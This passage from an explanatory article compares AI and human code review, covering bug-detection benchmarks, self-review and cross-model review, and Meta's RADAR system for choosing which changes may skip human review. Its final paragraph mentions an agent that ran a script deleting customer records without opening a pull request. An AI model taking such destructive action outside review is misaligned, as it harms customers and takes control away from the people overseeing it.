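Pereira and colleagues got the lowest results partly because they used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and gave them little more than the text of the change, while the reviewers in the first benchmark could search the whole project. Models have also improved quickly. In the first benchmark, the average for both kinds of bug rose from 48% with a model from February 2026 to 72% with one from July.

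The 64% in the second row is the most useful figure for judging what AI review adds, because these bugs had already got past any human review. But it covers only bugs that somebody later noticed and reported. Yang and colleagues also write that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that humans and the best AI reviewer together catch 82%. The 50% follows from their decision to take half of the bugs from human reviews, so it doesn't measure human skill.

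AI reviewers' bug detection rate was up to 25.5% lower in two large private repositories belonging to one company than in open-source projects. In the private repositories, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other code or of how the system behaves. The open-source bugs and their fixes may also have been in some models' training data. Detection was also lower for larger changes and for changes that mixed several kinds of file.

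In the Django test, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly rejected only two of the 35 correct changes (6%). Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, rejected between 6% and 20% of them, depending on the effort setting. In the benchmark with 1,000 bugs, Claude Opus 5 listed about six problems per change, but nobody measured how many of those were real. A tool can also make useful comments and still miss most defects. Other AI models judged 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, although the tool found only 8% of the known defects.

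The Django test also allows a rough estimate of how review affects merged code. If 16.7% of the changes that pass the usual tests are wrong, accepting only those that Claude Opus 5.5 approves at high effort lowers the share to 8.8%, at a cost of 12 cents per change.

This could be too pessimistic. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checks, so accepting some of them may have been right. Shen and Zhang work for a company whose product has an AI model review every change, but their conclusion that no setting is a strong gate doesn't promote that product.

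There is much less evidence from real projects. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* that projects merged 45% of pull requests on which only automated reviewers had commented, compared with 68% of those on which only people had. They attribute the gap partly to useless comments, which were the majority on 60% of the abandoned pull requests that had only automated reviews. But they did not examine the comments on merged pull requests, so it is unclear whether those were better. Some pull requests may also have received no human comments because no maintainer wanted them. And the merge rate doesn't measure errors in the code that was merged.

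AI comments do not necessarily make human reviewers better. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

### Does a model miss its own errors?

Models recognize many of their own errors when asked to look for them. *Broken by Default* (2026) had models review 89 pieces of code they had written, each with a security weakness that a program had mathematically proved. The models recognized 79% as vulnerable, so they had the knowledge to notice most of the weaknesses but had not applied it while writing. Because all 89 pieces were vulnerable, a model that flagged every piece it reviewed would have scored 100%.

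The benefit of review depends on how much the model has already checked. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 benefited from reviewing its own drafts but Claude Opus 4.7 did not, probably because Claude had already caught most of what a second reading could find. Reviewers also sometimes replaced correct code with code that failed.

Having the same model review code again seems to add little. Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 repeat 20 of its reviews, and it reached the same verdict every time, though with so few repeats the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* gives a theoretical reason to expect little benefit from repeated review. An author and a reviewer from the same model family learned from similar data, so they tend to miss the same things. The reviewer also has nothing to compare the code with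 unless somebody supplies a separate statement of what it should do.

A model from a different company should be a more independent reviewer, but it is hard to measure how much this helps. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that an outside reviewer may do better because it is more capable, not because it is different. Models from different companies also caused harm in many of the same replayed incidents, so their errors are far from independent.

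Suppose, generously, that human and AI reviewers at the company that doubled its output miss errors independently, that people catch 35% of the errors in changes they review, and that AI reviewers catch 55%. With the coverage in the first table, 62% of errors would have got through before the target and 41% in 2026. But there were 3.1 times as many changes, so the total number of errors getting through would have doubled, even if longer changes contained no more errors than short ones. To keep the total from rising, the checks would have had to catch 80% of all errors.

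### Should a person approve every change?

The best argument for requiring human approval is that people know things that are not in the code, such as whether a company stores salaries in dollars or cents. The drop in AI reviewers' performance on private code suggests that this kind of knowledge matters. In the benchmark with 1,000 bugs, people were also better than AI reviewers at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, though worse at noticing severe bugs.

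Accountability is another reason. Rahman and colleagues argue that reviewers need to know who can vouch for an AI-written change and who will maintain it. If the change fails, someone has to understand it well enough to repair it.

However, requiring approval does not give reviewers more time to read the changes. At the company that doubled its output, most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. Amazon's disputed sign-off rule would have left senior engineers with the same shortage of time. If reviewers approve most changes without reading them, the company can hold someone responsible for an error but is no more likely to catch it.

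The other extreme is the "lights-off" software factory, in which AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. The case for it has become much stronger in 2026. Ordinary review by one colleague probably catches between 20% and 50% of errors, while the best AI reviewer found 64% of bugs that people had missed. These figures come from different kinds of research and are not directly comparable, but AI review no longer looks clearly weaker than human review.

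Automated review is also far cheaper than human review. In the benchmark with 1,000 bugs, a review by Claude Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes. At that price, reviewing 10,000 changes a year would cost about $30,000. At 150 lines an hour and an average of 290 lines per change, human reviewers would need about 19,000 hours, which is full-time work for roughly ten people.

Yang and colleagues still conclude that people need to be involved, because the best reviewer missed more than 20% of the bugs. Some agents also accepted misleading descriptions of a change, and they seldom ran the code to check, with Claude Opus 5 doing so in only about 10% of its steps. Tests help, but an agent that misinterprets a request may repeat the mistake in its tests. Pereira and colleagues say that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide whether to merge changes, although their results come from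 older models.

Missing a third of errors may be acceptable for a change that is easy to undo, especially if the company releases it in stages, but not for a script that deletes customer records.

### Choosing changes by risk

The third position is that people should read only the changes most likely to do harm. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and keeping track of which code nobody reads. Meta does this with a system called RADAR. An AI-written change goes through roughly these steps:

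1. **Source.** The system checks where the change came from. A set of AI instructions for a routine job, such as removing unused code, qualifies only if its changes have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely reverted or rejected them. Code that falls under financial reporting rules is excluded.
2. **Risk score.** A model trained to predict incidents ranks the change. For trusted routine jobs, the safest 50% of changes can continue. For other AI-written changes, only the safest 20% can.
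3. **AI review.** A language model reads the change. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident, and everything in the change must belong to a safe category, such as formatting or additional tests.
4. **Delay.** The change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

A change that fails any of the first three steps goes to a human reviewer. Changes written by people go through a similar process, but by default only the safest 5% qualify.

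By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The revert rate for RADAR-reviewed changes was a third of the rate for other changes, and their production incident rate was a fiftieth.

These results do not show that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR is designed to select simple changes. Adams and colleagues say that they did not measure a causal effect. But a company deciding which changes may skip human review mainly needs to know that those changes rarely cause incidents, and the evidence for that is good.

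The paper gives only relative rates, though, so the number of incidents is unknown. It also divides by all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that RADAR did not merge. If none of the unmerged changes caused an incident, the incident rate for merged changes would be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, which is still very low. During the rollout, Meta raised one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The published rates cover the whole period, so they can't show whether incidents became more common afterwards.

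The risk score can also direct reviewers to the changes most likely to cause incidents. Adams and colleagues give the example that flagging 10% of changes can catch 60% of those that cause incidents. If reviewers catch half of the errors in the changes they read, reading only the flagged changes would prevent 30% of incidents, while reading everything would prevent 50%.

Reviewers could then spend more time on each flagged change, or two people could read it. If this raised their detection rate from 50% to 80%, they would prevent 48% of incidents, compared with 50% if they read every change at the old rate. This may be optimistic, since risky changes are often large and complicated, which makes their errors harder to find. The flagged changes may also contain more than a tenth of the lines.

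A risk score is based on past incidents, so it may underrate kinds of errors that have not yet caused an incident. Developers could also learn to make changes look safer, for example by splitting them up, as developers at Google did to avoid approval checks. Having people review a small random sample of the changes scored as low-risk would help a company notice both problems.

The customer script would fail RADAR's first step because it is a one-off with no track record, so a person would have to review it. But the agent ran the script without opening a pull request, so a rule about which changes people should review would have helped only if the agent's permissions had prevented it from deleting records before the review.
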